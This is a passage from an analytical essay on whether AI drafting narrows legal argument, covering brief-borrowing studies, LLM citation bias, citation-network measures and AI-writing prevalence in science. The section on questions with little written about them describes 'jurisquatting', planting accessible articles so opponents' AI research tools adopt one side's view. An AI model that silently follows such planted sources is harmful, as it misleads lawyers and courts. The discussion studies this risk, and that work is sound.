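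The proportions seem stable over time. Bennardo and Chew describe Thomas Marvell's study of 112 state supreme court cases from the early 1970s. In that study, the lawyers had cited a little less than half of the authorities in the opinions, and the courts had used about a sixth of what the lawyers cited. Several law clerks told Marvell that they hardly used the briefs, or used them only as a starting point for research.

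This independent research is an obstacle to the feedback loop. If every tenant's lawyer files the same AI-drafted argument that a disabled lock violates the right to quiet enjoyment, an appeals court may still find cases that none of them mentioned. But those cases may only support the same argument, because a court can do its own research on quiet enjoyment without considering essential services. The sample also excluded unpublished opinions, which resolve most federal appeals.

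Chew and a colleague later applied the same measure to appeals from 1957, 1987 and 2017. Citations in briefs and opinions overlapped less in 1957, before electronic research, than in either later year. This casts doubt on some scholars' theory that West's printed digests confined lawyers and judges to a shared "universe of thinkable thoughts", since the overlap should then have been greatest in 1957. The evidence is not decisive, because computers also make it easier for clerks to look up every case in a brief, which would raise the overlap regardless of how lawyers thought.

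### When judges borrow the wording

Judges can also take language for their opinions from briefs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Much Do Supreme Court Opinions Borrow from the Briefs?* describes a 2008 study by Pamela Corley, who ran plagiarism software on opinions from three terms of the US Supreme Court. The average overlap with the winning side's brief was about 10%. One opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had a 41% overlap with a brief.

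*All Copying Is Not Created Equal* (Feldman, 2016) reports a similar average over a much longer period. Across almost 10,000 briefs from 1946 to 2013, the Court's opinions shared an average of 9.55% of their language with each brief. The software counted passages of at least six words if at least 80% of the wording matched. It therefore missed arguments that a justice had reworded, and it could count a passage that the brief and the opinion had both taken from a third source.

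Corley found that the justices borrowed more from high-quality briefs, from briefs that matched their politics, and in cases that got little press attention. The last finding fits the Irish trial, in which the busiest court responded most. In both settings, judges seem to rely more on readily available text when they have less time for a case or less reason to dwell on it, as would be true of an ordinary dispute about a door lock.

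Feldman points out that later courts repeat the language of earlier opinions, so the exact phrasing affects how they decide. Suppose a model drafts a brief that defines an essential service as "a utility necessary for health", and the judge copies the phrase into an opinion. The next tenant with a disabled lock will have to argue that a lock is a utility, though the statute may not use that word. Feldman told The New York Times that justices seemed to be using briefs "as a template" and accepting other people's framing of a case.

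Lawyers may also have good reason to follow one another. *Does Lawyering Matter?*, which used briefs to predict judges' decisions, found that briefs citing the same cases as other briefs tended to succeed, while citing unusual cases was "a losing strategy". The study doesn't show that the citations caused the result. Lawyers with weak claims may cite unusual cases because the standard ones don't support them. But a legal-research tool trained to recommend whatever winning briefs cite would learn the pattern regardless of its cause, and would steer lawyers toward the standard cases even when an unusual one fitted their client better.

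### Which sources AI models recommend

Most evidence on which sources models tend to cite comes from science. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues ran an early test in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*. They had GPT-4 suggest references from memory for machine-learning papers that appeared after its training data ended. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), which reviews this work, reports that the suggestions strongly favored highly cited papers, recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues.

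*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found the same preference for famous work in ten newer models. Depending on the model, the median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, while the median paper in the four fields studied had between 50 and 100. That comparison exaggerates the models' contribution, though, because human researchers also cite famous papers more often.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with people more directly. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed the sentences that contained citations. They then gave six models the sentences on either side and had them write a replacement with the same number of references. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the missing text.

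When people and models cited work for the same purpose, the models usually chose papers with more citations, up to about 4.5 times as many. The difference was greatest in sentences that endorsed earlier work and much smaller in sentences that criticized it, where two models chose less-cited papers than people did. But the papers that models cited critically were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose.

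The models' citations were also less critical. About 19% of the human citations disagreed with earlier work or contrasted it with the author's own, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' citations. When the human sentence was critical, the model's replacement was also critical only 35% to 51% of the time. Giving one model, GPT-5.1, access to web search made little difference. Another model classified the citations, but human annotators who labelled some of the sentences saw the same tendency.

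Nobody seems to have run this test on legal briefs, and the result may not carry over, because a lawyer often has to cite the leading case that binds the court and has to explain why an unfavourable precedent doesn't apply. If models also rarely criticise the cases they cite in briefs, that would weaken the kind of work that concerns Cyphert and colleagues. For example, an appellate lawyer who wants to change the law on lockouts has to explain what is wrong with the leading case, so a draft that cites it with approval would be of little help.

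Models can also widen the range of citations. In Liu and colleagues' sample, people cited themselves or their direct co-authors in 7% to 10% of cases, while every model did so in less than 2%. A lawyer who always starts from the firm's old briefs might find unfamiliar cases by asking a model. Better search helps too. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) tested a system that reads a whole paper, writes its own search terms, and follows the citations in the papers it finds. The system found about ten times the share of relevant literature that an ordinary keyword search did.

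A legal tool of this kind might find the forgotten decision on heat and water that supports the tenant. It would have more trouble finding a decision that no later court has cited, because no citations lead to it. The lawyer would still have to decide to use what the tool found.

### Questions on which little is written

A tool that searches the web has fewer sources to choose from when a legal question is new. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database of invented citations, describes in the paper *Adversarial Inputs* how a party could exploit this by publishing its own view on a question few others have written about, expecting the other side's AI to find it and be influenced by it.

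Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, gives an example from France. No French government has ever adopted a budget by ordinance, without a vote in parliament, and nobody is sure whether the Council of State, the highest administrative court, or the Constitutional Council could review it if one did. Scholars had debated the question mostly in paywalled journals, but Denys de Béchillon, a prominent constitutional lawyer, had written a free blog post that favoured the Council of State.

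When Charlotin asked AI models the question, they tended to answer that the Council of State was competent, and relied mainly on that post. One of the tools, a product for lawyers called Harvey, acknowledged contrary views only later. Some models answered that the question was open, especially when Charlotin asked in French, but they too relied heavily on de Béchillon.

This was an informal test, and de Béchillon may well be right. It also doesn't show that models always follow the only accessible source, because in most of Charlotin's attempts they also cited a free blog post that favoured the Constitutional Council, though they rarely used it for more than background. They may have relied more on de Béchillon's post because of his reputation or the directness of his answer. A lawyer who saw both posts in the footnotes could wrongly conclude that the model had weighed the two positions.

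Charlotin calls the deliberate version of this "jurisquatting" and admits that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary scholarship. A professor who explains a new question to the public does much the same thing as a lawyer who plants an argument for a pending case. Charlotin suggests looking at whether the writer has an interest in the outcome, whether the piece appeared before the debate had really begun, and how much official authority the writer has. A government department's FAQ page could have a large effect, since developers train models to prefer authoritative sources.

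An interest group could easily influence how lawyers treat phone-operated locks. Suppose a landlords' association publishes a clear, free article explaining that a lock is not an essential service, and the only opposing articles are in subscription journals. Drafts that models write for tenants may then present the association's view as the law, and tenants' lawyers may drop the argument before any judge has ruled on it. A tenants' group could just as easily publish first. In both cases, most lawyers would start from one side's answer to a question no court had decided.

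Judges who ask a model to weigh the briefs could also be affected. In their study of AI judges, Suttle and Lillis write that a good judge has to be open to persuasion without simply adopting the better advocate's view. They cite earlier research in which models were easier to persuade on subjective questions than on factual ones, and larger models and models built for step-by-step reasoning were harder to persuade. A new legal question has no settled answer for a model to rely on, so it probably belongs with the subjective questions.

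### What checking catches

Invented citations are a good test of whether lawyers check their sources and opponents expose their mistakes. These should be the easiest errors to catch, because anyone who looks up the case will find that it doesn't exist.

The checks often catch errors, but late. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court sanctioned lawyers who had filed a document from ChatGPT that cited nonexistent cases. In that case, as in the thousands of others on public trackers, the check before filing had already failed. Such errors can also get past a judge's chambers, as they did in the orders that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew.

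Legislatures have the same problem. Charlotin quotes a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that translators at the European Parliament have found references to non-existent laws in texts drafted by its members. The translators found the errors because their job requires them to read every line, though they aren't there to check the law.

No one can say what share of invented citations goes unnoticed, but it depends partly on whether the people checking them miss the same ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the opposing lawyer misses 20% of invented citations and the judge's staff also miss 20%. If they check independently, 4% get past both. If they rely on the same software and it always misses the same citations, 20% get past both.

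Models invent many references when they work from memory. Liu and colleagues found no match in their publication database for 18% to 61% of the models' references, compared with 13% of the human ones. They attributed the difference to references the models invented or garbled.

Newer models and better search should reduce the number of invented references, but that won't necessarily make citations more varied. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the two models that invented references most often were the least biased toward famous papers in their real references. A model that invents fewer references might therefore cite the best-known work more heavily, although two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

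A citation to a real and relevant case will pass every check, even if a thousand other lawyers have cited it for the same point. The landlord's lawyer will gladly tell the judge if one of the tenant's cases doesn't exist, but has no reason to mention that the tenant overlooked the statute on essential services. Only the tenant's lawyer or the court is likely to raise it. Judges still did a good deal of their own research in the 2017 appeals that Bennardo and Chew studied, before language models were available to help. If a clerk now asks the model that drafted the tenant's brief whether anything is missing, it may suggest quiet enjoyment again instead of the statute.

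## What citation networks show about how doctrine changes

If lawyers and judges keep relying on the same sources, the pattern should eventually show up in the cases that courts cite. In a citation network, each case is a point, with an arrow to each earlier case it cites. Researchers have used these networks for about twenty years to study how American law changes. Their results provide a pre-AI baseline for judging any claim that AI has narrowed doctrine.

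### Hubs and authorities

*Network Analysis and the Law* (Fowler, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) maps the 26,681 majority opinions that the US Supreme Court issued between 1791 and 2005. Its citation data come from Shepard's, a service that lists the later cases citing a given decision.

Even without AI, the justices cited some opinions far more than others. The average opinion received 9.1 citations from later majority opinions, but half received five or fewer, and one received 355. Only about one citation in nine included any real discussion of the earlier case.

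The simplest way to measure a case's importance is to count the arrows pointing to it. But this gives a passing mention in a minor opinion the same weight as a citation in a leading one. Fowler and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from web search that gives each case two scores. A case has a high authority score if good hubs cite it, and a high hub score if it cites good authorities. (They call these inward and outward relevance.) The definitions are circular, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats two steps until the proportions stop changing:

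authority score = sum of the hub scores of the cases that cite it

hub score = sum of the authority scores of the cases it cites

This example uses four invented cases. Cases A and B are old decisions, A on quiet enjoyment and B on heat and water as essential services. Case C cites both, and case D cites only A. If every hub score starts at 1, the first round gives these results.

| Case | Cites | Authority score | Hub score |
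|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 2 | 0 |
| B | none | 1 | 0 |
| C | A and B | 0 | 3 |
| D | A | 0 | 2 |

In the next round, A's authority score is 3 + 2 = 5 and B's is 3. B's score has risen from half of A's to three-fifths, because B's only citation comes from the better hub. After many rounds, the ratio settles at about 62%.

To test the scores, Fowler and colleagues used them to predict how often courts would cite each case the following year, allowing for its age and its citations the year before. A one-standard-deviation rise in a case's authority score raised the chance of a Supreme Court citation by 51%, compared with 32% for the same rise in the raw citation count. The authority score also predicted state court citations better. But the raw count did better for the federal appeals courts, where it raised the chance by 40%, compared with 25% for the authority score. A researcher looking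 for AI's effects in those courts should therefore not assume that the more elaborate measure is better.

An authority score, unlike a citation count, can fall. *Dennis v. United States* and *Barenblatt v. United States*, two Cold War cases about communists, began to lose authority around 1973, mainly because the cases citing them had become weaker hubs. Whole subjects also rise and fall. In 1955, 19 of the top 20 authorities involved Congress's power over interstate commerce, but by 2005 most of the top 20 involved the First Amendment. Housing cases would barely appear in such a ranking, so a study of lockouts would have to calculate scores within housing law.

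### How precedents rise and fade

In *The authority of Supreme Court precedent*, Fowler and Jeon (2008) used a network of 30,288 opinions to track how often the Court's opinions cited earlier cases. Hardly any eighteenth-century opinions did. The share rose slowly from about 1800 and levelled off at around 90% by 1900.

It then dropped sharply under Chief Justice Earl Warren, from 1953 to 1969. Later courts also cited the Warren Court's decisions less. Fowler and Jeon suggest that the opinions may have given later judges little guidance, or that the more conservative justices who followed may have avoided them.

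Part of the drop may come from how the Court printed its decisions. From 1957 to 1970, the main section of its official reports included many short, unsigned rulings in cases without oral argument. Fowler and colleagues removed these from the 2007 network because they would have distorted it. Fowler and Jeon kept unsigned opinions, and brief rulings tend to cite little. A change in publishing can thus look like a change in legal reasoning, and the same confusion could affect comparisons of records from before and after AI.

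Cases gain authority at very different speeds. Ten years after *Roe v. Wade* (1973) recognised a right to abortion, it had more than twice the authority that *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) had at the same age. *Brown* held segregated public schools unconstitutional, but it set no clear rule for other disputes, and its authority grew as later civil rights cases applied it. Cases that experts list as important took an average of 25.5 years to reach their peak authority, compared with 27.2 years for other cases.

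Important cases sometimes ranked high in the citation network before experts recognized them. *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), a free-speech decision, was among the top ten authorities in the pre-1979 network. A leading guide to the Court omitted it from its 1979 edition but included it by 1997.

Fowler and Jeon also found that cases the Court overruled had usually been much more important than average. The decisions that replaced them quickly gained even more authority. When overruling an important case, the Court took particular care to ground the new decision in other precedents. Heavy citation can therefore accompany a major change in the law, and an appellate lawyer who wants to overturn a rule may need to cite more old cases than one who defends it.

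### The long decline in disruptive opinions

An opinion changes the direction of doctrine if later judges cite it and stop citing the cases that came before it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When Common Law Ages*, measured this in almost four million US opinions from 1800 to 2000, using a disruption index:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later cases that cite the opinion but none of the earlier cases it relied on, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the earlier cases. If six later opinions cite only a new ruling on door locks, two cite both the ruling and the earlier cases, and four cite only the earlier cases, D is (6 − 2)/12, or 0.33. *Brown* also scores 0.33. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed segregation, scores 0.03.

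The average score fell steeply during the nineteenth century and levelled off in the twentieth. American doctrine was becoming less disruptive long before AI, so a low score for recent opinions wouldn't show that AI had stopped the law from changing.

Lee and colleagues suggest that judges struggle to rethink doctrine when there is so much of it. Each doubling of the population was associated with about 3.3 times as many published cases in total. But the link between volume and disruption disappeared when they considered only 1937 to 2000 and accounted for the Supreme Court's politics. In that period, judges issued less disruptive opinions when the justices were more ideologically divided. These are correlations, so they don't show whether a large increase in AI-drafted cases would make judges more cautious.

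Disruption also differs from novelty. A highly original opinion on door locks would not redirect the law if no later court followed it.

### When one set of leading cases replaces another

In *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks* (2007), Leicht, Clarkson and colleagues looked for distinct periods in the Supreme Court's history. For each case, they recorded only the years in which later opinions cited it. Their software started with random guesses about a few typical patterns, matched cases to the patterns, adjusted the patterns to fit those cases, and repeated the last two steps.

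When sorting cases into two groups, the software put nearly all cases from before 1937 in one and nearly all later cases in the other. Some division between old and new was likely, because an opinion can't receive citations before it exists. But the date is informative, because in 1937 the Supreme Court abruptly began upholding economic regulation that it would previously have struck down, after President Franklin Roosevelt proposed adding justices. A different method, which grouped cases by the links between them, also found a break around 1937.

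With four groups, the software separated out the years 1897 to 1937. Legal historians call this the *Lochner* era, after a 1905 decision against a state limit on bakers' working hours. The Court struck down nearly 200 regulations in that period.

Leicht and colleagues also tracked the average age of the ten cases with the highest authority scores. It rose for decades at a time, as the same cases stayed on top, then dropped suddenly as younger ones replaced them. The drops came around 1900, 1940 and 1970, although the last may partly reflect the growing number of cases the Court decided. The pattern resembles the evolutionary version of path dependence. It also means that it is normal for the leading cases to grow older for a few years without being replaced.

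### Doctrine as a family tree

*The Genealogy of Law* (Clark and Lauderdale, 2012) estimates which earlier case each opinion mainly builds on. Most network studies record only whether one opinion cites another, but this one counts how many times. Its model gives each opinion a single parent, the case it mainly builds on, and assumes that the expected rate of citation falls by the same proportion with each further step through the tree. If that proportion were one half, an opinion would be expected to cite its parent twice as often as its grandparent. The software tries many possible trees and favours those that best fit the actual counts.

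They built trees for 20 areas of law, using Supreme Court cases since 1953. In the abortion tree, *Roe* has nine children. One of them, *Bellotti v. Baird*, concerned parental consent and has four children, each filling in details of the consent rules. A separate branch from *Roe* deals with when a fetus is viable. The software had no information about what any of these cases concerned, except that they were all categorized under abortion.

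Most cases in the 20 areas are not the direct source of any later case. Those that are average about seven years old when the later case appears, and few are the source of a new case after more than two decades.

Counting repeated citations also reveals changes that don't appear in a simpler network, which counts each citing opinion only once. In 1992, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* replaced *Roe*'s main test for abortion laws. Later opinions relied more on *Casey* but still cited *Roe* at least once, so *Roe* kept its high authority score in the simpler network. (The Court overruled both in 2022.) A brief could cite the heat-and-water decision once in a long list and devote ten pages to quiet enjoyment, and the simpler network would count both authorities equally.

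The tree's main weakness is that it allows each case only one parent. A ruling that a door lock is an essential service might descend equally from an eviction case and a heating case, and the tree could show only one of them. Clark and Lauderdale tried allowing two parents and found that the simpler trees fitted nearly as well. But they tested cases within established areas of law, and a new argument may join areas that lawyers have kept apart.

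### Finding sudden shifts

A newer method tracks which authorities courts cite together. *Multiscale Euclidean Network Trajectories* (Ezoe and Hisano, 2026) uses opinions from CourtListener to build one network for each year from 1939 to 2018, linking two authorities whenever the same opinion cites both. It then gives every authority a position in each year, chosen so that the positions predict which pairs opinions cite together. If many authorities change position at once, citation habits have shifted.

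The method separates this movement into independent directions, so a change in one area of law doesn't hide a change in another. On artificial data with six planted changes, it scored 0.965 out of 1 for finding them, compared with 0.833 for the best competing method.

In the court data, one direction followed cases about police searches and officials' immunity from lawsuits, and it shifted in the late 1980s, early 1990s and early 2000s. Another shifted in 2006, 2012 and 2016, but it mixed cases on equal protection, excessive force, punishment and several other subjects. Ezoe and Hisano conclude that the shifts correspond to recognizable doctrinal regimes. This is convincing for the police cases but less so for the mixed group, because Ezoe and Hisano interpreted the shifts after seeing which cases had moved.

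An earlier study of US case law, *Hypergraph Change Point Detection using Adapted Cardinality-Based Gadgets* (2024), found shifts in 1965, 1967, 1988 and 2020. Its researchers set the software to return the four highest-scoring years, so it would have returned four regardless of the data. They link the 2020 shift to disputes over public health and privacy. Anyone using only 2020 to 2022 as a pre-ChatGPT baseline could therefore mistake the effects of the pandemic's end for those of ChatGPT.

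Two features of the 2026 data would cause problems in a study of AI's effects. Ezoe and Hisano kept only the 1,000 most-cited authorities from each decade, which removes the rarely cited ones that AI might displace first. Their network also treats different printed sources for one decision as separate points, so *Imbler v. Pachtman* appears twice, once for each of two case reporters. If AI drafting tools led lawyers and judges to list fewer reporters for each case, the network would change even if they cited the same decisions.

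### How a new line of doctrine would appear

An appeals court might rule next year that a phone-operated lock is an essential service, citing both the heat-and-water decision and a leading case on unlawful eviction. If no earlier opinion had cited the two together, the pairing would be the earliest sign of something new, and it would be visible on the day of the ruling.

Over the next few years, other courts may cite the ruling repeatedly when deciding whether it covers holiday flats or lifts. If they eventually stop citing the heat-and-water decision, the ruling's disruption score will rise. If no court follows the ruling, only the unusual pairing will remain.

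The network wouldn't show what anyone argued. A tenant can cite the heat-and-water decision to show that courts read the statute generously, while the landlord cites it to show that the statute covers only utilities. Both citations produce the same arrow. Some arguments produce no arrow at all, because a lawyer can reason directly from the words of a statute or a lease. The problem is worse in many other countries. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026), which covers 100 million Ukrainian court decisions, explains that courts there mainly cite legislation instead of earlier cases.

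Citation scores can also miss cases that lawyers consider important. *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2024) describes a study of the European Union's Court of Justice in which some "symbolic" cases had a large effect on doctrine but never got high authority scores.

### What homogenization would look like

If AI is narrowing legal argument, four things should change in briefs and opinions on the same unsettled question.

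If legal reasoning became more homogeneous, citations would concentrate on fewer cases. The formula for the effective number of arguments can measure this if p is each case's share of all citations and the samples being compared are equal in size. Concentration can also be healthy, because everyone should start citing a higher court's decision when it settles a question.

If AI homogenized legal reasoning, lawyers and judges would make fewer first-time pairings of authorities. A raw count of new pairs would mislead, because a document that cites k authorities contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Going from 20 authorities to 30 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 435. In *The New Pro Se*, AI-flagged complaints that weren't on court forms cited more densely than others, so AI could produce many more new pairs without any new thinking. The share of pairs that are new is a better measure, though it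 will also tend to fall over time as lawyers use up the obvious combinations. Researchers would also have to remove invented citations first, because a pair that includes a nonexistent case will usually count as new.

If AI-written work makes legal reasoning more uniform, fewer dormant cases would come back into use, though AI search tools could easily help revive more of them. A researcher could call a case dormant if no opinion has cited it for 20 years, then calculate what share of dormant cases courts cite again each year. A revival should count only if the brief or opinion discusses the old case, since most citations are passing mentions.

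Opposing briefs would become more alike. Their overlap is the number of cases both sides cite, divided by the number that at least one side cites. If the tenant and the landlord each cite 20 cases and share 8, the overlap is 8/32, or 25%. If they share 12, it is 12/28, or 43%. Some overlap is desirable, because good lawyers answer the other side's best cases. The landlord's lawyer has also usually read the tenant's brief before replying. Excluding cases that the trial judge or the opponent had already cited would better show whether each side still finds different cases through its own research.

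Any of these changes could have a cause other than homogenization. The case for homogenization would be much stronger if all four appeared together on questions that no higher court had settled, and stronger still if a count of the arguments themselves, like the one Kim and colleagues made for essays, also fell.

### A test using early and late adopters

Comparing 2019 with 2026 would mix AI's effect with everything else that changed in those years. A better test would compare courts or practice areas where lawyers took up AI early with similar ones where they took it up late:

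effect = (change among early adopters) − (change among late adopters)

Suppose the effective number of cited cases falls from 40 to 30 in courts that adopted AI early and from 40 to 36 in courts that adopted it late. The first group fell by 10 and the second by 4, so the estimated effect of AI is a drop of 6. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Researchers could check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts over the ten years before ChatGPT.

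Adoption would be difficult to measure because AI-text detectors are unreliable on legal text, and a lawyer who never opens a chatbot may still use a research service with a model built in. The dates when law firms or public defenders' offices bought AI tools might be a better guide. AI's influence would also reach late-adopting courts, because their judges read opinions from early-adopting ones, and this would make the estimated effect too small.

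The comparison should also match courts by workload, because overworked courts may adopt AI sooner and might have relied on fewer cases even without it. In the Irish Wikipedia trial, the busiest court responded most to easily available material.

New judges bring new preferences, so a change in a court's membership can change what it cites. The Supreme Court's citations changed after the Warren Court, too early for software to have been the cause. To account for this, researchers could study only judges who served throughout the period, or compare briefs, which depend less directly on who is on the bench.

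The growth in pro se filings could affect the result in either direction, so researchers should analyse those filings separately from lawyers' briefs. Otherwise the average could change because more people are suing without a lawyer, even if lawyers' arguments stay the same.

The main American studies end too early to show the effects of AI-written work. Fowler and colleagues' data end in 2005, Fowler and Jeon's in 2002, Clark and Lauderdale's in the Court's 2009 term, and Ezoe and Hisano's in 2018. Lee and colleagues stopped at opinions from 2000 so that later courts would have about 20 years to cite them. By the same standard, nobody could score an opinion from 2026 until about 2046.

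Briefs could provide an answer years before any effect on doctrine would be visible. RECAP already holds federal filings from before and after ChatGPT's release, and Ezoe and Hisano extracted their citations with a free program called eyecite. A researcher could use the same program to measure how concentrated the citations in those briefs are, how often briefs cite authorities together that were not previously paired, and how much opponents' citations overlap.

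## What has happened in the scientific literature

Researchers have measured AI-written text far more thoroughly in science than in law. Millions of scientific papers are free to download in full, and most follow a standard layout, so they are easy to compare from year to year. Science therefore offers early evidence of what happens to a profession's ideas when most of its members write with AI.

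### How many papers show signs of AI writing

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate that 89% of papers in PubMed Central, the US National Institutes of Health's free biomedical archive, showed signs of AI help by December 2025, up from 19% across 2023. They studied nearly 1.2 million papers from the archive. They tracked 379 words, such as "potential" and "delves", that had become much more common in abstracts by 2024, and extended each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how often it would have appeared without AI.

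In December 2025, for example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the earlier trend predicted 33%. The simplest estimate of AI use is the gap of 17 percentage points, but this is too low because some AI-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. The correction for a detector's false alarms works here too, with the predicted 33% as the false-alarm rate. If every AI-edited abstract contained "these", the AI share would be 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Some don't, so 25% is a minimum. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore looked for any word from a large group, chosen so that nearly every AI-assisted paper would contain at least one. On simulated papers, the method came within two percentage points of the true share.

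Several earlier estimates were much lower because they relied on the simple gap. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched a database covering all fields and concluded that AI had helped with more than 10% of papers published in 2024. The estimate is conservative because Gray assumed that, without AI, the marker words would have kept spreading at their fastest earlier rate. For the same year, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that the share in biomedicine was 52%. Reading full papers also raises the figure; their December 2025 estimate from abstracts alone was 68%.

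The method depends heavily on the predicted share of papers that would contain the listed words without AI use. When Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed list of words to compare countries, 95% of papers from 2025 contained at least one. Their estimate of 68% AI use implies a predicted share of about 84%. If people writing without AI had picked up these words from AI prose, raising the true share to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. Surveys support a high figure, though. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

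A paper counts toward the 89% even if AI helped with only one paragraph. Longer sections offer more chances to find such a paragraph, so Holzwarth and colleagues also compared 255-word passages across sections. In December 2025, 68% of passages from discussion sections, where scientists interpret their results, showed signs of AI. The figure for methods sections, where they describe what they did, was 32%.

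### Help with wording and help with ideas

This difference doesn't show that models now do much of the interpreting. A researcher in Seoul who works out an argument in Korean and has a model translate it leaves the same traces as one who asks a model what the results mean. Help with language probably explains a good deal of the total. In 2025, the estimated share was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the United Kingdom.

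Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, cite a survey of 816 scientists in which those who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to use it for other research tasks, including framing ideas. Researchers can't tell from marker words which papers had that kind of help, so to find out whether ideas have narrowed, they have to compare what the papers are about.

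### More papers on fewer topics

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, and used a language model to find the 310,957 (0.75%) whose titles and abstracts showed that the research used AI.

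Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner. Some of these differences may reflect which scientists choose to use AI, but the advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

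To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into an embedding, then measured the diameter of the space covered by random batches of AI papers and of other papers. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe this pattern as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular problem without building on one another's results.

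The 4.63% is the difference between two groups of papers. It doesn't show that science as a whole narrowed by that much. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so the overall range could have stayed the same. Science would narrow if researchers left other topics for the ones that suit AI. Hao and colleagues found that AI work clusters where data are plentiful, and that a topic's earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference.

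The study also mostly covers AI that doesn't write briefs. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that recognise images. A biologist who used ChatGPT only to write up an experiment would usually count as a non-AI scientist. Results for the period since 2023 show the same pattern, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and to attract more citations, depending on how the researchers use it. The papers can still cover a smaller range as a group if many of them depart from past work in the same direction, as in the toy-design experiment with the brick and the fan.

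### Whether ideas have converged since ChatGPT

Several studies look more directly at the years in which scientists began writing with language models, and their results conflict.

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) found signs of convergence. For each year from 2015 to 2025, they took 300 papers in each of eight fields and compared them with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. The comparison group stayed the same size, so growth in the literature couldn't produce more matches by itself. From 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.43% of a paper's text closely resembled a passage in the earlier work. By 2025 the figure was 1.34%, and a quarter of papers had at least one such passage.

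Shared wording doesn't explain all of this. A language model classified 139 of the matching pairs from 2025 as expressing the same scientific idea, more than five times the yearly average for 2015 to 2020. The increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so language models can't have started it, though they may have sped it up. Nearly 99% of the text in 2025 still had no match.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found little change in the range of topics. They measured how much terminology overlapped between randomly chosen pairs from a set of 2.5 million full papers. Topic diversity was flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been falling since 2015 and fell slightly more slowly after 2021. In the health and life sciences it seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when they removed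 105 stock phrases about licences, data sharing and authors' roles. Journals had standardised their formats at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

Both findings can be right. A single passage that echoes earlier work hardly affects the average distance between randomly chosen papers, so repetition could spread for years before the measured range of topics narrowed.

Individual scientists have meanwhile been entering new fields more often. Zheng and colleagues followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and found that 35.5% published in a field new to them in 2025, up from 30.4% in 2022. Within the major fields, papers also spread more evenly across topics. The scientists who wrote most with AI already moved between fields more than others before ChatGPT. The gap widened afterwards, which may mean that AI made it easier to enter an unfamiliar field.

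In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 69,209 health informatics papers. They found that AI-assisted papers each covered fewer topics and stayed closer to the centre of those topics, but cited more references and drew them from a wider range of subjects.

*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares papers by where the first author worked. Abstracts from institutions in countries where English isn't dominant had been more distinctive than the rest, but they lost part of that lead after 2022. The study did not measure AI use, but the pattern resembles the result of the metaphor experiment, in which second-language writers contributed the most variety until AI supplied the ideas.

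### Grant proposals, the nearest thing to a brief

A grant proposal is more like a brief than a research paper is, because its author has to persuade an official body to grant a request. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected confidential proposals, including rejected ones, from two large US universities, along with all public awards by the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) from 2021 to 2025. They scored each abstract by how much it differed from the work the same agency had funded the year before.

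They then compared proposals by the same investigator and found that those with more AI involvement were closer to recently funded work. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement lowered an award's distinctiveness ranking by about 5 percentile points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH.

To check whether AI had changed only the wording of proposals, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewriting barely changed the distinctiveness scores, which suggests that the more AI-assisted proposals differed in substance. But this doesn't prove that AI suggested the safer projects, because an investigator who is short of time might choose a safe project and also rely on AI to write it up.

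The same increase in AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no detectable difference at the NSF. If an agency rewards proposals that resemble those it funded last year, applicants have good reason to write similar ones.

### When journals went online

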